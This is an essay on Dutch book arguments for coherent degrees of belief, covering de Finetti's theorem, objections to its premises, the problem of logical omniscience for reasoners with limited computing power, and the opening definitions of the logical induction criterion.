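# Dutch book arguments with bounded bettors: how the logical induction criterion compares with the classical case for coherent probabilities

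## The classical argument: incoherent prices and a sure loss

A Dutch book argument uses bets to defend the claim that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms of probability. She may be almost certain that 2 + 2 = 4, fairly confident that a train will be on time, and undecided about the toss of a coin. Philosophers and statisticians usually represent these attitudes by numbers between 0 and 1. If the numbers violate the axioms, a bookmaker could make a set of bets with her, called a Dutch book, on which she loses money however things turn out.

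Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea of a Dutch book in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926). Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) identified degrees of belief with betting rates and called them "coherent" if no set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. Nobody is sure where the word "Dutch" comes from, though Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955) attributes the term to bookmakers.

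In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published the logical induction criterion, which adapts the argument to reasoners who cannot compute every consequence of what they know. Its bettors have limited computing time, and it forbids only winnings that grow without limit over infinitely many days. How much this change weakens the argument depends on how the classical version works.

### Beliefs as prices

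A share in a sentence is a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner's price for the share is the amount at which she will either buy or sell it. In the argument, this price counts as her degree of belief, or credence, in the sentence. If her price for "it will rain tomorrow" is 0.70, she will buy the ticket for 70 cents. She will also sell it for 70 cents and owe the buyer a dollar if it rains. Her price scales with the payout, so she values a ticket that pays 100 dollars at 70 dollars. She must be willing to take either side of the bet because the bookmaker chooses the side.

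The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms in their usual form, which in terms of prices comes to this:

- No share has a price below 0.
- A share in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has a price of exactly 1.
- If two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B.

A supplement to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives about the smallest possible example of a Dutch book. A reasoner prices the sentence S and its negation, not-S, at 0.51 each. By the second and third axioms, the two prices should add up to 1, not 1.02. The bookmaker sells her one share of each.

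| | S is true | S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both shares | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Payout on S | 1 | 0 |
| Payout on not-S | 0 | 1 |
| Net result | −0.02 | −0.02 |

She loses 2 cents either way, and would lose 20 dollars if each share paid 1,000 dollars. If she had priced both sentences at 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought both shares from her for 98 cents and collected the dollar. This book is synchronic because every bet in it uses prices she holds at one time. Diachronic books combine prices from different times.

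The bookmaker uses different trades to exploit violations of each axiom. If a reasoner puts a negative price on a share, she will pay him to take it and may also owe him a dollar when it settles. If she prices a tautology at 0.90, he buys the share from her for 90 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. For additivity, suppose a race has a single winner, and she prices "Alpha wins" at 0.30, "Bravo wins" at 0.20 and "Alpha or Bravo wins" at 0.60. The bookmaker sells her the last share for 60 cents and buys the other two from her for a total of 50 cents. She loses 10 cents whoever wins the race, because anything she collects on the combined share she must pay out on one of the others.

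### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's theorem generalizes the recipes. If a set of prices violates the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which the reasoner loses in every possible world, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence. The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because reasoners who obey them might also face a sure loss. Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares it to the observation that people who break some rule will eventually die, which is true but no reason to follow the rule. The argument also needs the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every world. Kemeny and Lehman proved this independently in 1955.

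A geometrical picture, again due to de Finetti, yields both halves at once. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the blog M-Phi, explains it. The reasoner's prices are the coordinates of a point c. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every sentence true in that world and a 0 for every false one. For the pair S and not-S, the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their probability-weighted averages fill the straight line between them, where the coordinates add up to 1, and the points on that line are the coherent prices. For any finite list of sentences, the coherent prices are likewise exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. Together they form the convex hull of the worlds, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The weights are the probabilities of the worlds, so the price of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which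 it is true.

A book is then a list s of stakes. Each stake is the number of shares the reasoner buys in a sentence, and it is negative if she sells. Her net result in world w is s · (w − c), which is the stake times the difference between the payout and the price, summed over all sentences.

Suppose c lies outside the hull. Let c* be the point of the hull nearest to c, and let the bookmaker choose the stakes s = c − c*. The prices lie on one side of the flat surface (a hyperplane, in more than three dimensions) through c* at right angles to s. Every world lies on the surface or on the other side. If some world lay on the same side as the prices, a small step from c* toward that world would lead to a point of the hull closer to c than c* is, which contradicts the choice of c*. So s · (w − c*) ≤ 0 for every world w. Therefore s · (w − c) ≤ −|s|², and in every world the reasoner loses at least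 the square of the distance between her prices and the hull.

For the prices (0.51, 0.51), the nearest coherent point is (0.50, 0.50). The stakes are therefore 0.01 of each share, and the loss is 0.0002 dollars. Multiplying the stakes by a hundred gives the book in the table. In the race, the three worlds are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which are the corners of a triangle. The prices (0.30, 0.20, 0.60) lie slightly off this triangle in the direction (−1, −1, 1), so the bookmaker has the reasoner sell Alpha, sell Bravo and buy the combination.

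Now suppose c lies inside the hull, so that it is a weighted average of worlds. Whatever the stakes, the reasoner's net result, averaged over the worlds with the same weights, is zero. Numbers whose weighted average is zero cannot all be negative, so the reasoner cannot lose in every world, which proves the converse. Colin Howson's *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* also notes that the converse follows from considering expectations.

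Coherent prices can still allow a book with a possible loss and no possible gain, contrary to the stronger converse stated in the M-Phi post. A reasoner who is certain of a sentence that could be false will pay a full dollar for its share. She gets the dollar back if the sentence is true and loses it otherwise. Her prices are still coherent, but they give no weight to the worlds in which she is wrong. Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book and treats the rule against it as a demand beyond the probability axioms.

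### The premises

The disagreement is over the five premises the argument needs to get from the mathematics, which nobody disputes, to a judgment about the reasoner.

1. The reasoner's prices express her degrees of belief.
2. Bets that are fair one by one are fair together.
3. The loss occurs in every possible world.
4. The bookmaker relies on no information that the reasoner lacks.
5. A reasoner who is open to such a loss is irrational.

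The prices at which someone will bet may not reflect her beliefs. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble for it at terrible odds, and her prices then reflect the value of a bus ticket more than her beliefs. De Finetti wanted the stakes kept small for this reason, though Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets. One can instead measure the stakes in units of utility, so that each unit is worth the same to her as the last. But utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximizing expected utility under some probability function. As Hájek points out, such a theorem is already an argument for probabilistic beliefs, which makes the Dutch book argument redundant.

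The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further difficulty, found by the philosopher Brian Hedden. A bet on H is called fair when its expected value is zero, and the standard calculation weights the winning case by the credence in H and the losing case by 1 minus that credence. This assumes that the credence in not-H is 1 minus the credence in H, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. The assumption fails for the reasoner who prices both S and not-S at 0.51.

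The premise about combining bets is called the package principle. Every book with more than one bet depends on it, and it has clear exceptions. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus, so she might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Hájek adds a case in which one bet disturbs another. He may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet spoils the second. Setting such cases aside doesn't help, because the conclusion is supposed to cover every violation, and a reasoner's only incoherent prices might be on sentences like these.

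Infinite packages of bets are more problematic. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces for Eve. She can eat any finite number without penalty, but God expels her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each single piece is worth taking, although taking all of them is a disaster. They conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book. The classical argument for the three axioms avoids this problem because its Dutch books need only finitely many bets.

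In the third premise, what "every" covers depends on which worlds count as possible. If a world has to respect only "and", "or" and "not", then "if b has property F, then something has F" is not a tautology, and a reasoner can price it at 0.90 without breaking an axiom. She will still lose for certain to anyone who buys the share at that price. Strengthening the second axiom to cover all logical truths leaves the same problem with "nothing is both red and green all over". If the axiom covers all necessary truths, it requires her to have been certain that water is H2O even before chemists discovered it. The theorem and its converse both hold only when the axioms and the definition of a sure loss use the same set of possible worlds. The loss is also sure only if she makes the bets and somebody settles them.

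The premise about the bookmaker's knowledge distinguishes a Dutch book from an ordinary bad bet. A bookmaker who has seen the result of a race can take money from anybody, coherent or not. But Hájek observes that he cannot expose a coherent bettor to a loss come what may, since his bets would have lost had the race gone otherwise. He needs only an incoherent bettor's prices and some logic to make a Dutch book against her. He need not be clever or hostile, since he could choose the right bets by accident. She could therefore in principle find the fault by thinking about her own prices, provided that she can do all the logic involved. Hájek says explicitly that the standard is an ideal for logically omniscient agents, who are certain of every logical truth.

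### What the loss is supposed to show

The last premise has two different defenses. The pragmatic one is that incoherent prices expose the reasoner to a loss of money that she could have avoided. This is plainly correct in a game Hájek describes, based on a proposal of de Finetti's. She must post prices, an opponent who sees them chooses the stakes, and he wins whatever she loses, so posting incoherent prices is bad play. Outside the game, she can decline the bets, or nobody may offer them, and the mere possibility of a loss is then a weak reason to avoid incoherent prices. Going to Venice creates the possibility of a painful death there, as Hájek remarks, and people reasonably go. A sure loss is not even the worst financial prospect, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

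The pragmatic reading also finds the wrong kind of fault in incoherent beliefs. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent beliefs. The threat of torture would make incoherence very unwise, but it would not show whether the beliefs were defective as beliefs.

On the other reading, the bookmaker only dramatizes the fault, which is an inconsistency in how the reasoner values things. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". One share in S and one share in not-S are together worth exactly a dollar in every world. The reasoner with prices of 0.51 values that dollar at 1.02 when it comes as two shares and at 1.00 when it comes as a banknote. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have defended this reading, and Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind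 inconsistency". The reasoner has this fault even if she refuses to bet, because she still values the same thing in two ways.

This is the better reading, but it applies to fewer cases than the theorem does. It depends on the package principle, because the value of 1.02 comes from adding two separate prices. It fits additivity well but fits the axiom about tautologies badly, because a reasoner who prices one obscure logical truth at 0.90 need not have valued anything twice. She may have failed to recognize it as a logical truth, which looks more like ignorance than contradiction.

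Christensen tried to avoid any appeal to preferences by arguing that incoherent beliefs "sanction as fair" a set of bets that cannot be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with what a person wants, so the defect belongs to the combination. It concludes only that incoherence is a defect of evaluation for a reasoner whose beliefs guide her valuation of bets in the standard way. A further argument would be needed to show that rational beliefs must play that role.

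Hájek raised an objection that affects the two readings very differently. If someone will buy or sell at the same price, every bet in a Dutch book against them can be reversed. The reasoner who prices S and not-S at 0.51 each can sell one share of each for a total of 1.02, pay out 1 and keep 2 cents in every world. By the same theorem, incoherent prices always allow a sure gain, and coherent prices never do. Hájek calls this the Czech book argument, and its mock conclusion is that one ought to violate the axioms.

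His own reply is to have the reasoner accept bets she considers favorable, as well as those she considers exactly fair. A coherent reasoner with prices of 0.50 will then buy both shares from someone who offers them at 0.49 each, and she too makes a sure gain of 2 cents. Any reasoner can now make a sure gain, but only an incoherent one can face a sure loss. A coherent reasoner who takes only fair or favorable bets has an expected result of zero or more, so she cannot lose in every world.

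The reply restores the asymmetry but doesn't support the pragmatic reading, because an incoherent reasoner may still do very well from her prices if the bookmakers around her are generous or incompetent. If the fault lies in her valuations, the sure gain is not a counterexample. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* argues that a guaranteed gain contradicts the assumption that all the prices are fair, just as a guaranteed loss does.

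## Why a reasoner with limited computing power fails the classical test

A reasoner who prices S and not-S at 0.51 each can find her mistake by adding the two prices, but most violations of the axioms are much harder to find. Even one violation exposes her to a Dutch book, and avoiding them all requires logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what she knows.

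Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) opens with the classic illustration, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would end in paradox.

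### One unknown theorem

The 10^100th decimal digit of π is far beyond the reach of any computer. A reasoner with no idea what it is prices each of the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" at $0.10. These prices are incoherent even though they add up to $1. If the digit is 7, for example, then "the digit is 7" follows from the definition of π and is true in every mathematically possible world, so its only coherent price is $1. Anyone who buys a share in that sentence from her for 10 cents is certain to receive a dollar, so this single bet is a Dutch book that loses her 90 cents in every such world.

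The bookmaker may not know the digit either. He could buy any of the ten shares from her for 10 cents. Exactly one of these purchases is a Dutch book, but neither he nor she can tell which.

Suppose a bettor who has not computed a particular digit of π sets equal prices for bets on its ten possible values. A bookmaker who has secretly computed the digit seems to have the same unfair advantage over her as one who has seen the result of a race. But the race could have gone otherwise and the digit could not, so under the classical argument her ignorance of the digit is a fault in her prices, while ignorance of the race result would not be. Someone who is wrongly certain that the digit is 3 also fails the classical test, although ten equal prices look far more sensible. A measure of how incoherent prices are could rank the two reasoners, but the classical test gives only a pass or a fail.

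The problem remains even if facts about π are not treated as tautologies. If a world has to respect only "and", "or" and "not", then "the digit is 7" is false in some worlds, and the ten equal prices in Savage's example are coherent. But the axioms still require a reasoner to be certain of every tautology from the start. The formula "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", known as Peirce's law, is a tautology, and a student who has just learned to draw truth tables may reasonably doubt it until she has filled in all four rows. The table for a formula with 300 different letters has about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the axioms require her to be certain of that formula too if it is a tautology.

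Under the wider reading of "logical truth", the probability axioms make strange demands on mathematicians. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. Andrew Wiles's first public proof contained an error, so some doubt was sensible even after he presented it. The probability axioms also required people to give the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma the same betting price before anyone had proved them equivalent.

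Hacking distinguished three ways in which such a truth can be out of reach. For the digit of π, there is a known algorithm, but running it takes too much computation. In other cases, nobody knows an algorithm, though one may exist. Until 1961, for example, mathematicians had no general procedure for telling whether a tangled loop could be undone without cutting it. In the third kind of case, no algorithm is possible. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth, however much computing power is available. A search through all possible proofs will eventually succeed if the sentence is a logical truth, but if it is not, the search may go on forever without the searcher ever learning that she can stop.

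### Checking coherence and computing coherent prices

Instead of trying to know every logical truth, a reasoner might only check whether her prices are coherent for a finite list of sentences built from n simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". By de Finetti's theorem, her prices are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the sentences' truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) across worlds. There are 2^n worlds, so she can't go through them one by one unless n is small.

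George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in NP.

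A short list of worlds is enough to certify that prices are coherent. If the prices of m sentences are coherent, they are a weighted average of the sentences' truth values in at most m + 1 worlds. Someone who is given those worlds and their weights can quickly confirm that the averages match the prices. Checking coherence is also as hard as any problem in NP. A price of 1 for a single compound sentence F is coherent exactly when some world makes F true, so a general method for checking coherence would also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a given formula can be true and is NP-complete. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can check coherence in polynomial time in every case.

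Checking whether given prices are coherent is hard, but finding some coherent prices is easy. A reasoner can pick one possible world at random, price every sentence that is true in it at 1, and price all the others at 0. No Dutch book against her exists, but she is now certain about things her evidence doesn't settle, such as next year's weather. The difficulty is finding coherent prices that also reflect her evidence.

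Suppose that a world must respect "and", "or" and "not" and must also make every theorem of the usual axioms of arithmetic true. Then no algorithm can give coherent prices to all the sentences of arithmetic, however long it runs on each. The proof shows that such an algorithm would let someone compute something that cannot be computed.

Suppose there were such an algorithm, and that it could calculate the price of any sentence to any desired accuracy. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list and go down it, accepting either each sentence or its negation. Let K be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, and suppose that the price of K is above 0. For the next sentence φ, additivity gives

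price(K and φ) + price(K and not-φ) = price(K).

At least one of the two prices on the left must therefore be above 0. The procedure calculates both more and more accurately until it can confirm that one is above 0, then accepts φ or not-φ accordingly. The new conjunction has a positive price, so the procedure can continue.

The accepted sentences form a theory T, which is complete because, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. T is also consistent with the axioms, because a conjunction that contradicts them is false in every allowed world and has a price of 0. Finally, T is computable, because we can check whether it contains a given sentence by running the procedure as far as that sentence.

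But no theory can have all three properties. Kurt Gödel's method produces a sentence G for which the axioms prove that G is true if and only if the procedure rejects G. Suppose the procedure accepts G. This is the result of a finite computation, so the axioms prove that the procedure accepts G, and therefore prove not-G. But T contains G. Now suppose the procedure rejects G. By the same reasoning, the axioms prove G, but T contains not-G. In both cases T contradicts the axioms, so no algorithm can compute coherent prices.

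The difficulty comes from requiring certainty about every theorem. If worlds had to respect only the three connectives, one could treat each sentence built without them as an independent fair coin toss and calculate the price of any compound sentence from its truth table. This would be slow, but the prices would be computable and coherent. The proof also allows for an algorithm that keeps revising its prices and approaches coherent ones without ever reaching them, which is the kind of algorithm the logical induction criterion describes.

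### Computable probability measures

Josiah Lopez-Wild shows in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026) that a computable probability measure cannot be finitely additive without also being countably additive. Finite additivity requires that the probability that one of finitely many incompatible possibilities occurs equal the sum of their probabilities, and countable additivity extends this to infinite sequences. De Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a fair lottery over the natural numbers. The probabilities would have to sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if every number has the same positive probability and to 0 if every number has probability 0. De Finetti accepted giving each number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1, which finite additivity allows.

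Lopez-Wild explains why a machine cannot compute this lottery. The machine receives a set of numbers as an endless code that gives more and more information about what the set contains. After reading a finite part of the code, it must print a first estimate of the set's probability. Suppose it has read that the numbers from 1 to m are in the set. This fits both the set of all numbers, which has probability 1, and the set of only the numbers from 1 to m, which has probability 0. Any estimate is therefore off by at least one half for one of these two sets. Reading more of the code first doesn't help, because the same problem arises for every m.

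The theorem covers measures on any countably generated algebra, which is a family of sets that can be built from countably many sets. It also assumes that the machine receives each set in this kind of endless code, which gradually gives more information about the set. This assumption matters because some countably generated families also have finite codes. One such family contains the sets of numbers that are finite or that leave out finitely many numbers. A finite code for each set can list its members or its omissions, with a mark to show which. A machine can read the mark and print 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others, so the resulting measure is computable even though it is merely finitely additive.

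Sentences also have finite codes, so the theorem does not show that a reasoner's computable prices for sentences must be countably additive. The theorem's agents are much less limited than real ones, because Lopez-Wild sets aside limits on time and memory and limits them only to what a computer could do in principle. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, likewise recommend computable probability theory as a model of more realistic reasoners. Neither approach yet supplies a new betting argument. The 2024 preprint of *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* lists a computable version of the Dutch book theorem among the things still missing.

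### Letting impossible worlds count

Several philosophers have tried to repair the betting argument by changing the set of worlds. De Finetti's theorem holds for any set of worlds, and a larger set has a larger convex hull, so fewer prices fail the test. If the set includes a world for each possible value of the digit of π, the reasoner with ten equal prices passes.

In Hacking's version, a possibility is open to a person, or "personally possible", as long as she does not know that it is false. As Dogramaci summarizes the rules, she must be certain of a logical truth only when she knows that it is one, and she must add the prices of two sentences only when she knows that they can't both be true. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, quote Hacking's answer to the worry that this is too lenient. A bookmaker can still show that she is irrational, but only if he knows no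 more logic than she does.

Hacking also changed how bets are settled. In the classical argument, a share pays if its sentence is true, whether or not anyone learns this. Under his rule, a bet pays only once people have found out the truth. If nobody ever computes the 10^100th digit, the bookmaker who bought the right share never receives his dollar, and the sure loss disappears. This is much closer to real betting, but it puts additivity in doubt. Suppose a buyer has to pay in advance for one share in S and one in not-S. She has good reason to pay less than a dollar for the two together, since people may never find out whether S is true, and she would then never get her money. One would have to specify when the stakes change hands, and what happens to them if no answer comes, before inferring anything about her beliefs from her prices.

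The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea into a norm called Personal Probabilism. It requires a person's prices to lie in the convex hull of the worlds that are personally possible for her, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. Pettigrew argues that she is irrational only if another choice is better in every one of these worlds. She is not irrational merely because another choice would in fact have turned out better, or because it is better in every world where water is H2O, when she has no way of knowing what water is. Pettigrew treats ignorance of logic in the same way.

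An example with three sentences, A, B and C, shows what the norm requires. C is in fact "A or B", but the reasoner has not yet looked at its structure, so all eight combinations of true and false are open to her, and any three prices between 0 and 1 are permitted. She could price A at 0.40, B at 0.30 and C at 0.20. When she notices that C is "A or B", four of the eight combinations are ruled out, and in the rest C is true exactly when A or B is. Her price for C must now be at least as high as her price for A and her price for B, and no higher than their sum. If she keeps her old prices, a bookmaker can sell her A for 40 cents and buy C from her for 20 cents.

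| | Net result of buying A and selling C |
|---|---|
| A and C both true | −0.20 |
| A false, C true | −1.20 |
| A and C both false | −0.20 |
| A true, C false | +0.80 |

The bets become a sure loss only once she has ruled out the world in the last row. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, she can rule out one more world, and the ordinary additivity axiom then applies to her in full.

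This approach also gives a partial answer to Savage's question about the cost of thinking. Pettigrew treats working out a logical fact as gathering evidence, and applies the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that a person making a decision never expects to do worse by first looking at free evidence. A person can therefore be criticized for not knowing a logical fact when working it out would have been worth more than it cost. Suppose someone can buy one of the ten shares in the digit of π for 10 cents. If she knew the digit she would make 90 cents, and without knowing it she expects to break even, so she should compute it only if this costs less than 90 cents. However, this calculation uses her current prices for the ten digits, and the theory provides no independent way to determine what those prices should be.

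Daniel Garber proposed a different repair in 1983. He wanted to explain how a scientist can become more confident in a theory on discovering that it implies something everyone already knew. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation gained support in this way from an irregularity in the orbit of Mercury. Here E is the old observation and H is the new theory. A logically omniscient reasoner has always known whether H implies E, so she has nothing to discover. Ruling out the worlds in which H is true and E is false doesn't change her price for H, because she is already certain of E and gives those worlds zero probability.

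Garber therefore added "H implies E" to the reasoner's language as a simple sentence with a price of its own. Suppose she is certain of E and divides her probability among four possibilities:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| H implies E | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| H does not imply E | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Her price for H is 0.40. When she learns that H implies E, only the first row remains, and her price for H rises to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Learning a logical fact has changed her opinion of the theory, but the increase comes entirely from the four numbers she started with. If both rows had contained 0.20 and 0.30, the same discovery would have left her price at 0.40.

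Garber also restricted the language to the sentences relevant to a particular problem, and required omniscience only about their truth-functional logic. Skipper and Bjerring report an objection by the philosopher Ellery Eells that even a small language contains extremely complicated tautologies, and that it would be wrong to insist on a price of 1 for all of them. The formula with 300 letters raises the same problem. They add that a restricted vocabulary is not why people fall short of omniscience, since people understand many sentences perfectly well and still lack the time or memory to work out how they are related.

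### Whether the relaxed standards require anything

Eells objected that Hacking had gone too far in the other direction. If the bookmaker may know no more than the bettor, he will also miss any incoherence that she has missed. Anyone unaware of being incoherent would then count as rational. Hacking had deliberately not required people to know even the simple consequences of what they know, because he thought such a requirement would soon lead back to omniscience.

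The objection is not decisive, because two people with the same knowledge can notice different things. In the example with A and C, the reasoner may know that C is "A or B" and still not have compared the two prices. A bookmaker who knows exactly what she knows could compare them and take her 20 cents. Eells is right only if the bookmaker must also share her oversights. But Hacking's standard demands very little of a person who has never examined how her sentences are related.

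Dogramaci makes a more general objection to a related view, the philosopher Robbie Williams's "doxastic probabilism." Williams's rules apply to the worlds that might be actual as far as the person is concerned, and a person may be uncertain even about which logic is correct. Dogramaci argues that nobody could break such rules. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a 50 percent chance of snow and a 75 percent chance of one or the other. If she thinks that it can't both rain and snow, she has broken the additivity rule. But one can always say instead that she thinks it might do both, in which case her numbers satisfy the rule. Since this more charitable description has no drawback, Dogramaci thinks it will always be the correct one.

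Dogramaci explicitly exempts Hacking's view from the charge, because what a person knows is not up to her in the same way. Pettigrew considers the charge as an objection to Personal Probabilism and replies that it confuses two claims. There is no sentence that everybody must be certain of, but it does not follow that a given person never has to be certain of anything. A logic teacher who has derived "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times has ruled out every world in which it is false. If a mental lapse leads her to price it at 0.50, she has broken the rule.

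This reply works if there are facts about what she has ruled out that don't depend on her prices. Pettigrew holds that there are, because reasoning and setting prices are separate processes and a fault can occur between them. He says little about when reasoning succeeds in ruling out a world. Williams faces a harder version of the same difficulty. In comments that Dogramaci reports, he suggested that the logic a person accepts might limit what she can regard as possible. Someone who accepts classical logic would then be unable to regard a contradiction as possible, whatever she might say. But if what she regards as possible must respect everything that follows in classical logic, she is again required to be certain of remote theorems.

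Personal Probabilism avoids that demand, but a reasoner can satisfy it most easily by not thinking. If she never looks at the structure of her sentences, she keeps all eight worlds open and may hold any prices she likes. When thinking would have benefited her, we can criticize her for this by appealing to the value of information, but not by testing her prices.

### Why there is no halfway point

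One compromise is to count only the impossible worlds that respect easy inferences. In such a world, the axioms could be true and a remote theorem false, but "it is raining" could not be true while "it is raining or snowing" was false. A reasoner would then have to get the easy inferences right without having to know every logical consequence.

Skipper and Bjerring show that one cannot exclude the obviously impossible worlds without excluding all the other impossible worlds too. Suppose A is true and B is false in some world, although B follows from A by a long proof. The proof is a chain of sentences from A to B, in which each sentence after A follows from earlier ones by one simple rule. Since A is true in this world and B isn't, there must be a first sentence in the chain that is not true there. That sentence follows by one simple step from sentences that are true, so the world violates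 an easy inference. A world that respects every easy inference must therefore respect every proof.

The same reasoning undermines the principle that a rational person should accept whatever follows by one simple step from what she believes. Dogramaci points out that anyone who always obeyed it would have to accept every consequence of her beliefs, since long proofs consist of simple steps. His alternative draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with trivial consequences. If someone believes that birds fly, she need not also form the belief that birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. She has to draw a consequence only if she is considering the question, or ought to be.

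Dogramaci applies this to degrees of belief. If a person is considering a sentence and her evidence puts her in a position to know it, she must raise her price for it to 1 on that evidence. If she is in a position to know that exactly one of several sentences is true, she must revise her prices so that they add up to 1. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed the murder must divide his confidence between them. "In a position to know" improves on Hacking's "know" because otherwise a person could escape the rules by refusing to believe what her evidence shows. Nobody is in a position to know Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof, so these rules did not require anyone to be certain of it in 1980.

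These rules about how to reason apply only when the relevant knowledge is within reach. Suppose someone prices p at 0.80 and q at 0.30 and then sees a proof that p implies q. According to Dogramaci, that person must raise the price of q or lower the price of p until q's price is at least as high as p's. The rule doesn't say which to change, so pricing both at 0.80 or both at 0.30 would satisfy it. Dogramaci concedes that it is hard to state conditions a person must meet before adopting a given price. His rules also rest on the plausibility of examples such as the detective and don't depend on a bookmaker.

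Skipper and Bjerring measure a reasoner's logical ability by the number of steps she can take. She has a set of inference rules and can reach any sentence she can derive by applying them at most n times. If her only rule is to infer A from "A and B", she needs two steps to get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A, because the first step only gets her to "A and B". A reasoner with n = 1 can take each of these steps separately but can't make the whole inference.

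Skipper and Bjerring's model allows worlds that violate logic in any way, and represents reasoning as a change in those worlds. Suppose "it is raining" is true in worlds with a total weight of 0.70, and "it is raining or snowing" is true only in some of those worlds, with a total weight of 0.20. The reasoner's prices for the two sentences are then 0.70 and 0.20. By taking one step of reasoning in each "raining" world that lacks the second sentence, she can add that sentence and raise its price to 0.70. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, and her price for A is x, then some course of reasoning with at most n steps brings her price for B to at least x. If she can prove a sentence without premises in n steps, she can also become certain of it.

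The rule describes what she can do, but nothing in the model requires her to take even one step of reasoning. Before she reasons, a bookmaker can sell her "it is raining" for 70 cents, buy "it is raining or snowing" from her for 20 cents and be sure of at least 50 cents. The model describes her position accurately but doesn't classify it as a fault. Franz Berto and Mark Jago have objected that a theory of rationality should specify which inferences a person ought to draw. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not do this because, as Harman argued, drawing every inference within reach would fill the mind with trivialities. That is a fair defense of the model, but it leaves no requirement for the betting argument to support.

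All these repairs constrain the reasoner's prices very little until she has found the relevant logical relation or could easily find it. Suppose she knows only that the 10^100th digit of π is exactly one of the ten digits. She may price each digit at 0.10, but she may also price "the digit is 7" at 0.991 and the other nine at 0.001 each. Both sets of prices add up to 1, and Personal Probabilism and Dogramaci's rules permit them equally.

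The second set still looks like a mistake, and a long run of bets shows why. Suppose she holds the same prices for each of the first million decimals of π, always before she has computed the digit, and buys a share in "the digit is 7" every time. She pays 991,000 dollars in total and gets back less than 100,000, because slightly fewer than 100,000 of those digits are sevens. She could not have known that any particular bet would lose when she made it, but a bettor could have profited from her without computing any digits in advance, by noticing how rarely sevens came up. The logical induction criterion restricts repeated losses to a bettor of this kind.

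## The logical induction criterion, clause by clause

The logical induction criterion turns the long series of bets against overpriced sevens into a general test. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say that a market satisfies the criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. They call such a market a logical inductor. Almost all the differences between the criterion and the classical argument come from the definitions of these terms.

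### Proofs and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a computable procedure that each day adds finitely many sentences to a list and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n, written D_n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The sentences could also be non-mathematical, such as descriptions of a webcam image, in which case the list would record observations.

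A world is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true. Garrabrant and colleagues call the set of these worlds PC(D_n), short for "propositionally consistent". Sentences that begin with "there is" or "for all" count as units with no inner structure, so a plausible world can break the laws of these quantifiers until the deductive process lists a sentence that rules out the violation.

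The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the list grows. If the process eventually lists every theorem of some theory, the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with the theory. Nobody can tell on a given day which worlds these are. A computer can only check whether a finite set of truth values fits the finite list so far.

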